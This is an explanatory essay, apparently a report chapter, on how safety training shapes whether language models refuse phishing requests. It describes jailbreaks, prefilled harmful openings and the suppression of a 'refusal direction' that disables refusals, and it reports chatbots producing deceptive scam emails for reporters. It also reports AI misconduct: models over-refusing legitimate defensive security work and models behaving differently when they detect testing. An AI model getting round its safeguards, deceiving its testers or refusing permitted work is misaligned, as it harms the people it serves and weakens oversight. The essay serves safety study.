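| 90% | 0.25 | About 1 in 54 million |
| 99.9% | 0.5 | 4.3% |

The last row suggests one reason to do supervised fine-tuning first. After training with the same reward, a model that hardly ever refused at the start still complies about a hundred times as often as one that already refused one time in ten. Training is also harder in practice because the grader can reward only the refusals a model produces, and a model that refuses once in a thousand attempts produces few.

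The formula also applies to the different emails the model might write. If the original 90% consisted of 60% plain emails and 30% polished ones, and the reward model penalises both equally, their probabilities fall to about 0.027% and 0.014%. Plain emails are still twice as likely as polished ones, so on the rare occasions when the model complies, the email is as good as before. This matters for whether safety training removes a skill, which a later section examines. If the reward model penalised polished emails by one extra point, with β at 0.5, they would become about seven times rarer relative to plain ones.

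The formula gives the ideal optimum for one request. A real network can't set the probability of each reply separately, because the same weights produce its answers to every request. Training might push compliance well below 0.04% or stop far above it. As refusals become common, there are also fewer failures to correct: at the optimum in the example, a batch of 1,000 replies would contain a compliant one less than half the time. The formula also doesn't predict how the model will respond to requests left out of training. Developers rely on the network to generalise from the requests they included, and they can check whether it does only by testing.

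### Training on written rules

A comparison records that a rater disliked a reply, but not why. Developers now also write a document describing how a model should behave and train the model on it. Anthropic calls its document a constitution, and the Fable 5.1 card describes the later stages of training as aimed at the constitution's values.

In constitutional AI, a version of this method that Anthropic published in 2022, a model drafts a reply to a harmful request, criticises the draft using a written principle, and rewrites it. The rewritten replies become examples for supervised fine-tuning. Next, a model reads pairs of replies and picks the one that fits a principle better. These choices replace those of human raters in training the reward model, while the mathematics of reinforcement learning stays the same.

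Written rules make it cheaper to change what a model refuses. For example, a developer that decides to allow phishing simulations for staff training can amend the text and generate new comparisons instead of hiring raters again. Outsiders can also read a published rule and object to it. But a model that misapplies a rule may repeat the same mistake thousands of times, while human raters tend to make different mistakes.

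### Training a model to reason about a policy

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they reply. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), reasoning allows the company's models to follow specific guidelines and policies. In "deliberative alignment", a method OpenAI described in 2024, a model receives a request together with the relevant policy, reasons about which parts apply and then answers. A grader with access to the policy selects the good examples. The developer removes the policy from the requests and fine-tunes the model on the reasoning and answers, so that it learns to reproduce the relevant parts of the policy without being given them. The developer then trains the model further with reinforcement learning, again using a grader with access to the policy.

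For the password email, the model might reason that the request is an attempt to deceive a particular employee, and that the policy forbids help with stealing passwords but allows advice on recognising phishing. It would then offer only the advice. Reasoning before replying should help with unfamiliar wording, because a model that has identified the purpose of a request depends less on the request's resemblance to a training example. It doesn't help if the request gives no sign of its purpose, a problem the next section discusses. The same weights also generate the reasoning and the reply, and either can go wrong.

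OpenAI has also trained GPT-6 Astra so that it can decline a wider range of dual-use requests (those that could serve either a legitimate or a harmful end) from users the company has flagged as potentially high-risk. The host has to flag these users, so this protection depends on both the model's weights and the service that runs the model.

### Running the test again

After retraining, the developer repeats the requests that exposed the failure. OpenAI trained GPT-4 to refuse malicious cybersecurity requests and expanded its monitoring. It judged the released version "significantly safer" than the early one but acknowledged that its measures varied in effectiveness. That judgment covers many kinds of harm and does not show how often the released model still wrote phishing emails. The model did write them for Hazell and for Heiding and colleagues in 2023, despite its refusals.

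Developers now keep old attacks and run them against each new model. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI assembled a fixed set of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's refusals) covering biology, violence and cybersecurity. Attacker models generated the prompts, and half came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of training. This precaution is sensible because a model that resisted only the familiar attacker might have learned to recognise that attacker's style.

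Astra refused at high rates, and more often than its predecessors, but the comparison is biased in its favor. OpenAI points out that the prompts were designed to defeat the earlier models, so those models were bound to do badly on them. The company's main benchmark of difficult conversations measures safe completions, which are replies that don't break OpenAI's policies. It has a similar bias because it consists of cases that existing models handled poorly, so its error rates are much higher than they would be in ordinary use.

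OpenAI also tests attackers that adapt to the model's answers over several turns, and counts the model as successful only if it withstands every one of n attempts. This standard is hard to meet. The ideal model from the worked example complies once in 2,450 attempts, so if each attempt is independent, somebody who asks 1,000 times has about a one-in-three chance of getting at least one email. A fraudster using a closed service might lose the account long before that, but no provider monitors the attempts of a fraudster who runs a model at home.

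Anthropic publishes more detailed rates. For the Fable 5.1 card, it sent its models harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages and counted the replies that didn't facilitate the harm. It did the same with legitimate requests on sensitive subjects and counted the refusals. It tested every model without a system prompt, the written instructions that a host places before every conversation. It repeated the tests with Claude.ai's system prompt on every model except Claude Mythos 5, which isn't available on that site. Other safeguards, such as monitoring, were off.

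| Model | Harmless replies to harmful requests, alone | The same, on Claude.ai | Legitimate requests refused, alone | The same, on Claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 99.53% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 99.20% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 96.94% | 99.54% | 0.01% | 0.59% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 97.09% | Not offered | 0.03% | Not offered |

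Fable 5.1 gave a harmful reply to about one request in 19 without the system prompt and about one in 210 with it, using the same weights. The system prompt also made all four models that received it refuse more legitimate requests. Anthropic grades strictly, and many of the replies it marked as harmful discouraged the user but still gave too much practical detail.

These rates are averages over subjects as different as drugs and extremism, so Fable 5.1's 94.67% is not its refusal rate for phishing. If all 16 areas counted equally, a model could reach that average with a perfect record in 15 of them and a harmless rate of only about 15% in the last. Nothing suggests that fraud is such an area. Anthropic traces most of the gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 to illegal drugs, with smaller contributions from disordered eating and targeted violence. OpenAI addresses fraud specifically but gives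 a comparison instead of a rate. It reports in its safety overview that GPT-6 Astra acts more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol when someone asks it to commit fraud as an agent, that is, by taking actions as well as writing text. The phishing-specific rates in *GuardPhish*, which ranged from almost total compliance to very little, are for open-weight models and can't be used as estimates for these closed ones.

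Newer models don't always refuse more. Anthropic found in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5, working as a coding agent, refused malicious cybersecurity requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also turned down more legitimate ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, from September, reports that of the models compared, Opus 5.5 helped most often with legitimate and dual-use security tasks and refused malicious ones least often. The Opus 5.5 tests were run without the full set of safeguards used in deployment, and the Sonnet 5 tests covered hacking tasks that have little to do with writing emails, so both results are better evidence about the trade-off between refusing malicious requests and helping with legitimate ones than about phishing.

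Single requests are also easier for a model to handle than long conversations. In Anthropic's longer tests, one of its models plays a user who follows a written brief and gradually steers towards something harmful. Reviewers found that Fable 5.1 sometimes helped before it had established what the user wanted, and sometimes gave in on a point it had earlier resisted. In a test about covert political campaigns, it helped with the ordinary messaging but declined to produce the posting schedule that would have made the accounts look independent. Anthropic has since released a newer version, which *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents as an upgrade, and the balance between helping and refusing may have changed again.

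### What a passed test leaves open

Suppose a developer sends a retrained model 1,000 requests for phishing emails and the model refuses them all. If the true rate of compliance were 0.3%, this would happen only about 5% of the time, so the developer can be fairly confident that the rate is below 0.3%. But this holds only for requests drawn in the same way as the 1,000. Perez and colleagues say the same of their own method, where a search that finds no failures is evidence of low risk only on the kind of cases it tried.

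Red-teaming cannot show that an untested kind of request is safe, however many tests are run. Ganguli and colleagues collected 38,961 attacks and found none that asked the model to write harmful code, although its training data included Python. The workers hadn't thought of it, or didn't know it was possible. The researchers also knew from their own informal testing of a successful kind of attack that appeared nowhere in the dataset.

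Models can now sometimes tell that they are being tested, and may behave differently when they do. Six days after publishing the Astra card, OpenAI revised it to stress that finding no failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings. Those tests check whether the model stays within its instructions and permissions. OpenAI gave the model's awareness of being evaluated as one reason for caution.

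Testing for phishing may have gaps if, for example, a developer tested emails thoroughly but barely tested scripts for phone calls. Anthropic's seven languages are Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian, which leaves out Spanish and its hundreds of millions of speakers. Refusals may well carry over to Spanish, but the rates in the table don't measure this.

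## Why phishing requests are hard to tell from legitimate ones

A tester who sends a model 1,000 phishing requests knows that all of them are phishing. Once the model is in use, requests come from strangers, and most people who want an email that gets readers to click a link want it for honest reasons.

A request is dual-use if the same reply could serve a legitimate or a harmful end and the request doesn't make clear which. Yuan and colleagues classify requests by their wording alone, as benign if they are clearly harmless, malicious if they state or strongly imply a harmful purpose, and dual-use if the purpose is unclear. For example, a request for help regaining access to an account could come from someone who has forgotten a password or from someone breaking into another person's account. A fraudster's request can therefore be dual-use or even look benign.

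Four requests show how little the wording may reveal:

| Request | Stated purpose | Resulting email | What makes it harmful or harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| An email that tricks an employee into giving a password | Theft | A password notice with a link | The theft, which the request states |
| A simulated phishing email for staff training | Training | The same notice | Whether the employer has approved the exercise |
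| A password-reset notice for a company's staff | Routine administration | The same notice | Whether the sender really runs the accounts |
| An urgent fundraising letter | Raising money | An appeal with a deadline and a donation link | Whether the charity exists and gets the money |

The first three requests could produce the same email, word for word. A phishing email copies a real notice, and a simulation has to resemble a real attack or it teaches the staff very little. The three cases differ in the sender's address, where the link leads and what happens to a password typed there, none of which is in the text the model writes.

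Fake fundraising letters, like fake password notices, are hard to tell from real ones. Reuters (2025) got Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to write an email inviting older people to learn about a charity that offered care and companionship. The charity was invented, but a real one could have sent much the same email.

A model can recognise a criminal request from its wording only if the sender is open about the purpose. Earlier messages may also reveal a plan, and a chatbot with web access could check whether a charity exists. But a freelance writer working for a real bank and a fraudster imitating that bank may give the model the same information.

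### Two errors and one threshold

A model can make two errors here. It can help a criminal, or it can refuse a legitimate user, which researchers call excessive refusal or over-refusal. Suppose the model could estimate the probability p that a request comes from a fraudster. Let H be the harm of helping a fraudster and R the harm of refusing an honest user. Helping has an expected cost of pH and refusing has an expected cost of (1 − p)R, so refusing is better when

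p > R / (R + H)

If helping a fraudster is 50 times as bad as refusing an honest user, a model should refuse when the chance that the user is a fraudster is above 1/51, or about 2%. Language models don't contain an explicit threshold, but training and instructions can make them more or less likely to refuse, which has a similar effect to changing one.

All the numbers in the following example are assumed. A service receives 100,000 requests for persuasive emails, of which 1,000 come from fraudsters. Its developer can choose among three settings:

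| Setting | Share of fraudsters refused | Share of honest users refused | Fraudsters helped | Honest users refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 90% | 20% | 100 | 19,800 |
| Middle | 70% | 5% | 300 | 4,950 |
| Lenient | 40% | 1% | 600 | 990 |

Because honest users far outnumber fraudsters, even the lenient setting refuses about 2.5 honest users for every fraudster it stops, and the strict setting refuses 22. The best setting depends on how much worse it is to help a fraudster than to refuse an honest user. If it is 10 times as bad, the lenient setting does the least total harm. At 50 times the middle setting does, and at 100 times the strict one does.

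Moving the refusal threshold reduces one error, refusing legitimate requests or fulfilling malicious ones, only by increasing the other. A model that is better at distinguishing the two kinds of request can reduce both errors. But if a fraudster and an administrator send identical requests and nothing else distinguishes them, no threshold can separate them.

Anthropic reported in June 2026 that, with Claude.ai's system prompt, Claude Sonnet 5 gave harmful replies less than half as often as Sonnet 4.6 but refused legitimate requests about one and a half times as often. Without the system prompt, it did slightly worse than Sonnet 4.6 on both, so one kind of error doesn't always fall when the other rises. Anthropic traces the extra harmful replies mainly to advice about drug doses and the extra refusals mainly to questions about explosives, such as safety procedures. A model can be too lenient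 on one subject and too strict on another, which an overall rate doesn't show.

Developers also set different thresholds for different harms. Because misuse of biology could be catastrophic, Anthropic accepts that its biology filters for Claude Fable 5 block some legitimate users. The service passes flagged requests to a model with less biological capability. Passing phishing requests to a weaker model would achieve little, since the Braunschweig experiment showed that even small models can write effective phishing emails.

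Competition also affects the threshold for refusing. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Reuters that having the least restrictive policies helps a company attract users. If so, developers may train their models to refuse fewer requests than the harm alone would justify, because the people who lose money to a scam aren't the chatbot's customers.

### When refusals fall on defenders

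Security staff have to discuss attacks to stop them. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,390 legitimate requests from a US competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of the requests overall, ranging from 6.6% for Llama 3.3 to 19.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These rates count vague answers that avoided practical detail as refusals.

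The models refused none of the requests about reading system logs, but 43.8% of those about hardening a system, which means closing its weaknesses before an attacker finds them. They refused 30.5% of requests with words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of the rest. The words were probably only part of the cause, because a statistical classifier that used a request's overall meaning predicted refusals much better than one that used only alarming words and claims of authorisation.

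Students were refused more often when they said they had permission. The refusal rate was 21.8% for requests that mentioned authorisation and 11.6% for those that didn't. People might mention authorisation mainly when they ask for something sensitive, so Campbell and colleagues also reworded the refused requests to leave the claim out. For the same set of tasks, the rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%, which is better evidence that the claim itself contributed. The paper also reports a 50% refusal rate for requests with both a claim of authorisation and an alarming word, but this is much weaker evidence because the paper's other percentages imply that only about ten requests fell into that group.

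It isn't obvious how much weight a model should give to a claim of authorisation. The claim is uninformative if honest and dishonest people make it equally often, and a reason for suspicion if fraudsters make it more often. Campbell and colleagues suggest that models may have learned to associate the claim with dishonesty from attempts to get past refusals. More recent models don't necessarily treat it with the same suspicion. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5 does.

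Verifying who is asking avoids some of this guesswork because it doesn't rely on what the request claims. Anthropic, for example, lets cybersecurity practitioners apply for exemptions from its filters through a verification programme. A similar check would suit companies that sell phishing simulations.

### Refusals that depend on the stated purpose

If training examples of harmful requests usually state a harmful purpose, a model may learn to react more to the stated purpose than to the task. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that evaluates AI models, reports results that fit this pattern in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). CAISI judged GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, to be probably the most capable open-weight model at the time.

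CAISI sent GLM-5.2 thirty requests for help with cyberattacks. It clearly stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose in each one, because many cybersecurity tasks have both legitimate and malicious uses. GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests, even when CAISI combined them with a publicly known jailbreak.

CAISI also gave GLM-5.2 ten exploit development tasks, which involved writing code to take advantage of known weaknesses in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model worked as an agent, with up to 300 turns per task, and never refused. CAISI concluded that the model's safeguards don't fully prevent it from helping with attacks when the request isn't openly malicious.

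The contrast is suggestive, but the two sets of tasks differed in more than their stated purpose. The 30 requests were single questions, while the 10 tasks required long sequences of actions, and a model trained to refuse in conversation may refuse less readily as an agent. A cleaner experiment would give the model the same tasks with and without a stated malicious purpose. Ten tasks is also a small sample, since a model that refused a quarter of such tasks would still have about a 6% chance of refusing none of the ten.

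Helping with exploit development isn't always an error either, since defenders write exploits to find out how serious a weakness is. Anthropic classes exploit development as high-risk dual use and uses filters around Claude Sonnet 5 to block it by default, but doesn't block looking for weaknesses by default. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 without added filters, as it would run on a user's own machine. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, likewise reports that safeguards largely didn't interfere with its tests of recent open-weight models.

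None of CAISI's tests involved phishing, so they don't measure how often GLM-5.2 would write a phishing email. They still show why a high refusal rate on openly criminal requests is limited evidence of protection. A model that judged requests only by their stated purpose would refuse the first of the four requests in the table and fulfil the other three. That would be right if the people making the other three requests were honest, but it wouldn't stop a fraudster who didn't state the purpose.

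### Limiting the answer

Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI found the same problem in o3, one of the company's own models, which was trained to comply or refuse. They gave it two differently worded requests for the same technical information about setting off fireworks from a distance. It answered the neutral request in full and refused the one that sounded slightly more suspicious. The information was equally useful or dangerous in both cases, so one of the replies had to be wrong.

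Their alternative, safe completion, judges the reply. During reinforcement learning, one grader gives the reply a safety score s between 0 and 1, and another gives it a helpfulness score h on the same scale. The reward is the product:

r = h × s

The request to trick an employee shows, with assumed scores, why it matters that OpenAI multiplies helpfulness by safety. A convincing phishing email might score 1 for helpfulness but 0 for safety, so it gets a reward of 0. A bare refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, so it gets 0.1. A refusal that also explains how staff can recognise such emails might score 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, so it gets 0.6. If OpenAI added the scores instead, the phishing email would get 1.0, almost as much as the bare refusal's 1.1.

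OpenAI also changed its written policy on wrongdoing. The old policy was based on whether a request sought, or closely resembled, advice on committing a crime. The new one is based on whether the reply would make a harmful act materially easier, so the model may describe common criminal methods in general terms. The model should still refuse someone whose stated intent is clearly to do harm, even if the information would otherwise be allowed.

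Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 safety-related requests from ChatGPT users, generating four replies to each. The fairest comparison used two models that differed only in safety training. The safe-completion model gave fewer unsafe replies than the other to dual-use requests and about as many to malicious ones. Its unsafe replies also tended to be less harmful. The gains were larger in a second comparison, where GPT-5's reasoning version was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use requests and 10 on malicious ones. But those two models also differed in design, training data and general ability.

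Human reviewers, who hadn't seen OpenAI's policy, then compared replies to 2,000 requests about illegal behaviour. In the controlled comparison, they judged 90% of the safe-completion model's replies safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model's reply more helpful 53% of the time and the refusal-trained model's 30% of the time. The rest were ties.

On malicious requests, the safe-completion model's safe replies scored more than one point higher for helpfulness on an automated four-point scale. But a bare refusal gets 1 point on that scale and a reply that only offers safety education gets 2, so a model can gain a point by explaining its refusals. Those refusals are better, but the model may not be any better at telling honest users from dishonest ones. Later research such as *ALTSTEER* (2026) also tries to make refusals more constructive, without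 moving the boundary between answering and refusing.

Yuan and colleagues don't report separate results for phishing, and their method probably helps less there. In biology, a model can explain a principle and leave out the laboratory procedure. A phishing email has no such part to leave out, because a fraudster mainly needs ordinary, believable prose. The model could avoid imitating a real bank. It could also give a security-training team a list of warning signs instead of a finished email, but the team would then have to write the simulation itself.

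### Testing chatbots with scams aimed at older people

In September 2025, Reuters published a test of six chatbots: ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok and Meta AI. Reporters asked them for phishing emails aimed at older people and for help planning a simulated scam campaign. The chatbots mostly refused when the reporters made a fraudulent purpose clear, though Grok sometimes complied. The reporters eventually obtained deceptive emails from all six with little effort.

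The refusals were also inconsistent. Grok refused one request and fulfilled the same request a few minutes later in a new conversation. Gemini refused one reporter and helped another with a similar request the same day. Claude and Gemini consistently refused one pair of requests that ChatGPT and Meta AI first refused and then fulfilled. Some inconsistency is expected, because reward training changes the probability of a refusal and a chatbot usually picks its words partly at random.

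GPT-5, released the month before with safe-completion training, first refused to write emails that would deceive older people. It then wrote three fundraising emails for a fictional non-profit, with places for links, and described them as ethical. These emails match the fundraising letter in the table of four. A grader that looked only at the text might well have passed them, because the deception was in how the reporter had proposed to use them.

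Reuters then tested whether people would click, working with Fred Heiding, who led the experiments on volunteers described earlier. The reporters chose nine of the most convincing emails from several dozen, leaving out Gemini's to keep the test small. Heiding sent several to each of 108 older volunteers from a retirement community and a computer club in California. They had agreed to take part in a study of email behaviour, which a Harvard ethics committee had approved.

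About 11% of the volunteers, or around 12 people, clicked. Two emails from Meta AI, two from Grok and one from Claude drew clicks, while those from ChatGPT and DeepSeek drew none. Reuters cautions that the test wasn't designed to compare chatbots. No group received human-written emails, so the result doesn't show whether the chatbots' emails worked better than ordinary scams. Reuters also cites a 5.8% figure from the security company Proofpoint for test emails that companies send to their own employees. That appears to be a rate per email, while the 11% is a share of people who each received several emails, so the two shouldn't be compared directly.

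Google said it had added safeguards after Reuters told it about Gemini's replies, but wouldn't describe them. Meta called the problem an industry-wide challenge and said it continued to test and improve its products. xAI and DeepSeek didn't respond. OpenAI declined to comment on the test results, but said that its model refuses requests that break its anti-fraud rules and that its investigators look for abuse and cut off offenders. Anthropic said that using Claude for phishing breaks its rules and can lead to suspension or a ban.

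## Whether safety training removes a capability or only the willingness to use it

During the Reuters test, Grok refused a request and then fulfilled the same request a few minutes later. It was very likely able to write the email the first time too, so the refusal must have had another cause. A model that refuses every time is harder to interpret, because its replies would look the same whether it couldn't write a phishing email or could but wouldn't.

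### Capability, willingness and knowledge

A capability is something a model can be made to do with a stated amount of effort. That effort might be an hour of rewording requests or a month of further training, and a model may lack a capability at one level of effort but have it at another. Willingness is the probability that the model will use the capability when asked, which testers can estimate by repeating a request many times. Knowledge is separate from both, since a model may know what phishing is and recognise a request for it, yet write emails that nobody would believe.

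Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, distinguish exhibiting a capability from possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it gives high-quality replies to a representative set of requests. It possesses the capability if some reasonable prompt would get it to give such replies. A prompt that supplies the skill itself isn't reasonable, so a developer can tell a model to translate French like a professional but can't give it a French–English dictionary. If a developer doesn't know any prompt that works, the capability is hidden from that developer. Elicitation is the search for ways to bring a capability out.

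Recognising harm and refusing to help can also occur independently. *Compositional Unalignment* (2026), which tests models that accept images as well as text, scores the two separately. A model shows "informed compliance" when it recognises a danger and helps anyway, and gives a "blind refusal" when it declines without showing that it understands why. A damaged model can look safe if it gives many blind refusals.

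Ignorance is rarely why current models help with something harmful. For *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), researchers asked each model to label the goals in their attack tests as harmful or harmless. In nearly every subject, the models labelled all of them harmful. (The researchers also counted a refusal to answer as "harmful", which flatters the models a little.)

### Two copywriters

Imagine two copywriters who both turn down a job writing a scam email. One writes very well but has an employer who forbids scams. The other has lost the ability to write persuasively after an illness. An observer could offer them scams all day and learn nothing about which is which. Other observations would tell them apart:

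| What the observer does | Copywriter under a ban | Copywriter who has lost the skill |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for a scam email | Declines | Declines |
| Asks for an honest fundraising letter | Writes a good one | Writes a poor one |
| Gets the ban lifted | Writes a good scam email at once | Still can't write one |
| Shows one good example | Didn't need it | Improves little, because one example can't teach the skill |

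Asking a model for a fundraising letter is an unusually good test of whether it can still write phishing emails, since an honest appeal and a fraudulent one can be the same text. The test isn't conclusive, because training could in principle produce a model that writes well in general but badly whenever it recognises a scam. Ruling that out requires removing the model's refusal and examining the phishing emails it then writes.

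### The argument that the ability remains

The case for thinking that safety training leaves the ability in place has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A base model learns to write persuasive, personalised text from ordinary writing.
2. Safety training rewards the model for declining harmful requests that it recognises.
3. Permitted work, such as marketing and fundraising, needs the same writing skills, so training keeps them.
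4. Therefore a safety-trained model can still write phishing emails.

The premises don't guarantee the conclusion, because a model might keep its skill for permitted work and lose it for scams. But this is much less likely given that almost everything in a phishing email can also appear in an honest one.

### What a base model can already write

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) provide the closest evidence about base models in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They gave 330 harmful instructions, covering 11 kinds of misuse, to two base models and their safety-trained versions, and had GPT-4 judge the replies. The base version of Llama-2-7B gave harmful replies to 68.6% of the instructions, compared with 0% for the safety-trained version. For Gemma-7B, the rates were 85.4% and 2.1%.

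So these models could produce harmful text before anyone had trained them to be assistants. But GPT-4 judged whether the replies were harmful, not whether they were persuasive, and a clumsy scam counts as harmful. It is fairly safe to infer that the models could also write good phishing emails, because base models are trained on so much advertising, business correspondence and fundraising, but these experiments did not measure how persuasively a model wrote before and after its safety training.

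The researchers then made the base models begin each reply with the words "I apologize, but I cannot". The rate of harmful replies fell to 2.1% for Llama and 1.0% for Gemma, with no change to the weights. An apology at the start of a text is usually followed by a refusal, and a base model has learned that pattern. Wang and colleagues similarly found that in Olmo 3 the first few tokens largely determined whether a reply was harmful.

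### What safety training changes

If a few words of apology can make a base model look safe, safety training could teach a model little more than to begin with those words. Qi and colleagues think this often happens. The safety-trained Llama began 96.1% of its replies to the harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and the safety-trained Gemma began 96.7% of its replies with "I am unable".

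To see how deeply safety training had changed the models, the researchers took a prewritten harmful answer to each instruction and, at each position in it, compared the probabilities that the two versions of a model gave to the next token. The versions disagreed strongly over the first few tokens and much less over the rest. Consistent with this, when a harmful answer had already been started for them, the safety-trained models' rate of harmful replies rose from near zero to over 50%.

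This matters for capability because of how a model assigns a probability to a whole email:

P(email) = P(opening) × P(rest of the email, given the opening)

Suppose safety training lowers the probability of a compliant opening from 0.9 to 0.0004 but doesn't change the probability of the email given that opening. The email becomes 2,250 times rarer. The tone, personal details and plausible reason to click that make it convincing all depend on the second probability, which stayed the same. In the earlier reward example, compliance also became rare, while plain and polished emails stayed in the same proportion to each other.

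The shortcut results from how developers train models. People who write example replies don't normally start a harmful answer and then refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with an apology rarely produces the later part of a harmful answer, so the grader rarely has a chance to penalise that part.

Developers can train more deeply than this. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) changed the order of the training examples and measured how strongly the resulting models suppressed unsafe text at each token position. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, average suppression was 9.0, compared with 3.3 under a standard method. Such a model is harder to push into a harmful reply. But the study measured how improbable unsafe text was, not how good it would be, so the result doesn't show whether the model became a worse writer.

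In *Jailbroken* (2023), Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt propose two general reasons why refusals fail. The first is competing objectives, which arise because developers train the same model to predict text, follow instructions and be safe. An attacker can word a request so that the first two aims outweigh safety. The second is mismatched generalisation, which arises because a model learns from far more varied text before safety training than during it. It can therefore understand and answer requests in forms that the safety examples never covered.

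They built attacks based on each idea and tried them on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3. One test set had 32 harmful requests from the developers' red-teaming, half of them adapted from attacks collected by Ganguli and colleagues. The other had 317 requests generated by GPT-4, filtered to keep only those that both GPT-4 and Claude refused. The attacks succeeded on more than 96% of the requests, including all 32 from the red-teaming, which past safety work had specifically addressed.

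A jailbreak changes the request but not the weights. If a model refuses a request in one form and fulfils it in another, the refusal can't have been due to a missing ability. This evidence is strong, but Wei and colleagues counted any on-topic reply as a success and didn't score its quality, though they remark that the replies often seemed informative and accurate. Their explanation is also less certain than their result. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the two causes they propose a prominent hypothesis and says that the specific reasons for such failures are still not well enough understood. The 96% figure describes models from early 2023. Newer models resist known attacks much better, which shows that developers have further reduced willingness but not whether they have reduced ability.

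### A direction inside the model that governs refusal

Other researchers have looked for refusal inside the network. While a model processes text, each layer represents it as a list of thousands of numbers. This list can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, just as two numbers fix a point on a map. A direction in that space is a pattern of change across all the numbers, as "north-east" is a pattern of change in two. Many researchers think models represent some concepts as directions, so the further a point lies along one of them, the more strongly the concept is present.

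In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues studied 13 open chat models from five families, ranging from 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. In each model, they found one direction in its internal activations that governed refusal. Suppressing it stopped the models from refusing most of 100 harmful requests, and strengthening it made them refuse harmless ones. For example, a Gemma model asked for three health benefits of yoga replied that it couldn't provide them because yoga could be dangerous.

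Suppressing a direction is close to lifting the copywriter's ban. Unlike further training, which might teach a model what it then writes, it supplies no harmful text to imitate, so whatever the model writes afterwards must come from what it had already learned.

The researchers also checked whether the models still worked. These are the scores for the largest model in each family, first as released and then with refusal suppressed:

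| Model | General knowledge (MMLU) | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Resisting common falsehoods (TruthfulQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 51.7 → 51.8 | 32.0 → 31.3 | 47.1 → 44.7 |
| Yi 34B | 74.9 → 73.5 | 65.0 → 65.5 | 55.4 → 51.9 |
| Llama-2 70B | 63.0 → 63.1 | 53.0 → 54.5 | 52.8 → 51.8 |
| Llama-3 70B | 79.9 → 79.8 | 91.2 → 90.8 | 61.8 → 59.5 |
| Qwen 72B | 77.2 → 76.5 | 75.5 → 76.3 | 56.4 → 55.0 |

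Scores on knowledge and mathematics tests barely changed, so refusal seems largely separate from the model's other abilities, as the argument requires. However, none of these tests measures persuasive writing, and Arditi and colleagues consider every measure they used flawed in some way. They also warn that the finding may not hold for larger models or the leading closed ones, and that nobody knows what the direction represents. It might represent "harm" or "danger" and lead to refusal only indirectly.

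### One direction or several

Later work found that refusal is more complicated. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) used a different method to search models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, and found many directions that control refusal. Some form cones, regions in which every direction has this effect. They also found directions that work independently of one another. This is a stricter condition than being at right angles, because two directions at right angles in one layer can still interfere when later layers mix them.

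Models also refuse for different reasons. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compares eleven kinds of refusal, including refusals to help with crime, replies that a question is too vague, and statements that a model has no body and so can't do what the user asks. Each kind had a different direction in three models of roughly seven to nine billion parameters. The cosine similarity between any two of these directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was typically between 0.4 and 0.6.

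Strengthening any of the eleven directions still had nearly the same effect. In the Gemma model, each one raised the refusal rate above 90% for both harmful and harmless requests. The directions differed mainly in how the model worded its refusals, such as by citing the law or saying it was confused. The effect of suppressing them varied more between models. In Gemma, suppressing the direction for a single kind of refusal never undid more than 14.1% of refusals across all the kinds, while in a Qwen model suppressing one such direction undid 73.5%. Joad and colleagues conclude that the different kinds of refusal share a common core and add features of their own. The claim that one direction governs refusal fits a given kind of refusal fairly well but fits refusal in general poorly.

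A model's judgment that a request is harmful is also partly separate from its refusal. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) identified a direction for each. The researchers gave models harmless instructions and asked whether those instructions could cause harm. Strengthening the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while strengthening the refusal direction generally left it at "No". The second result is ambiguous because a refusal signal might itself produce the word "No", and the researchers agreed in an online discussion that the refusal direction may work by eliciting such words. The change to "Certainly" is better evidence that the two are separate, because a push towards refusing wouldn't cause it.

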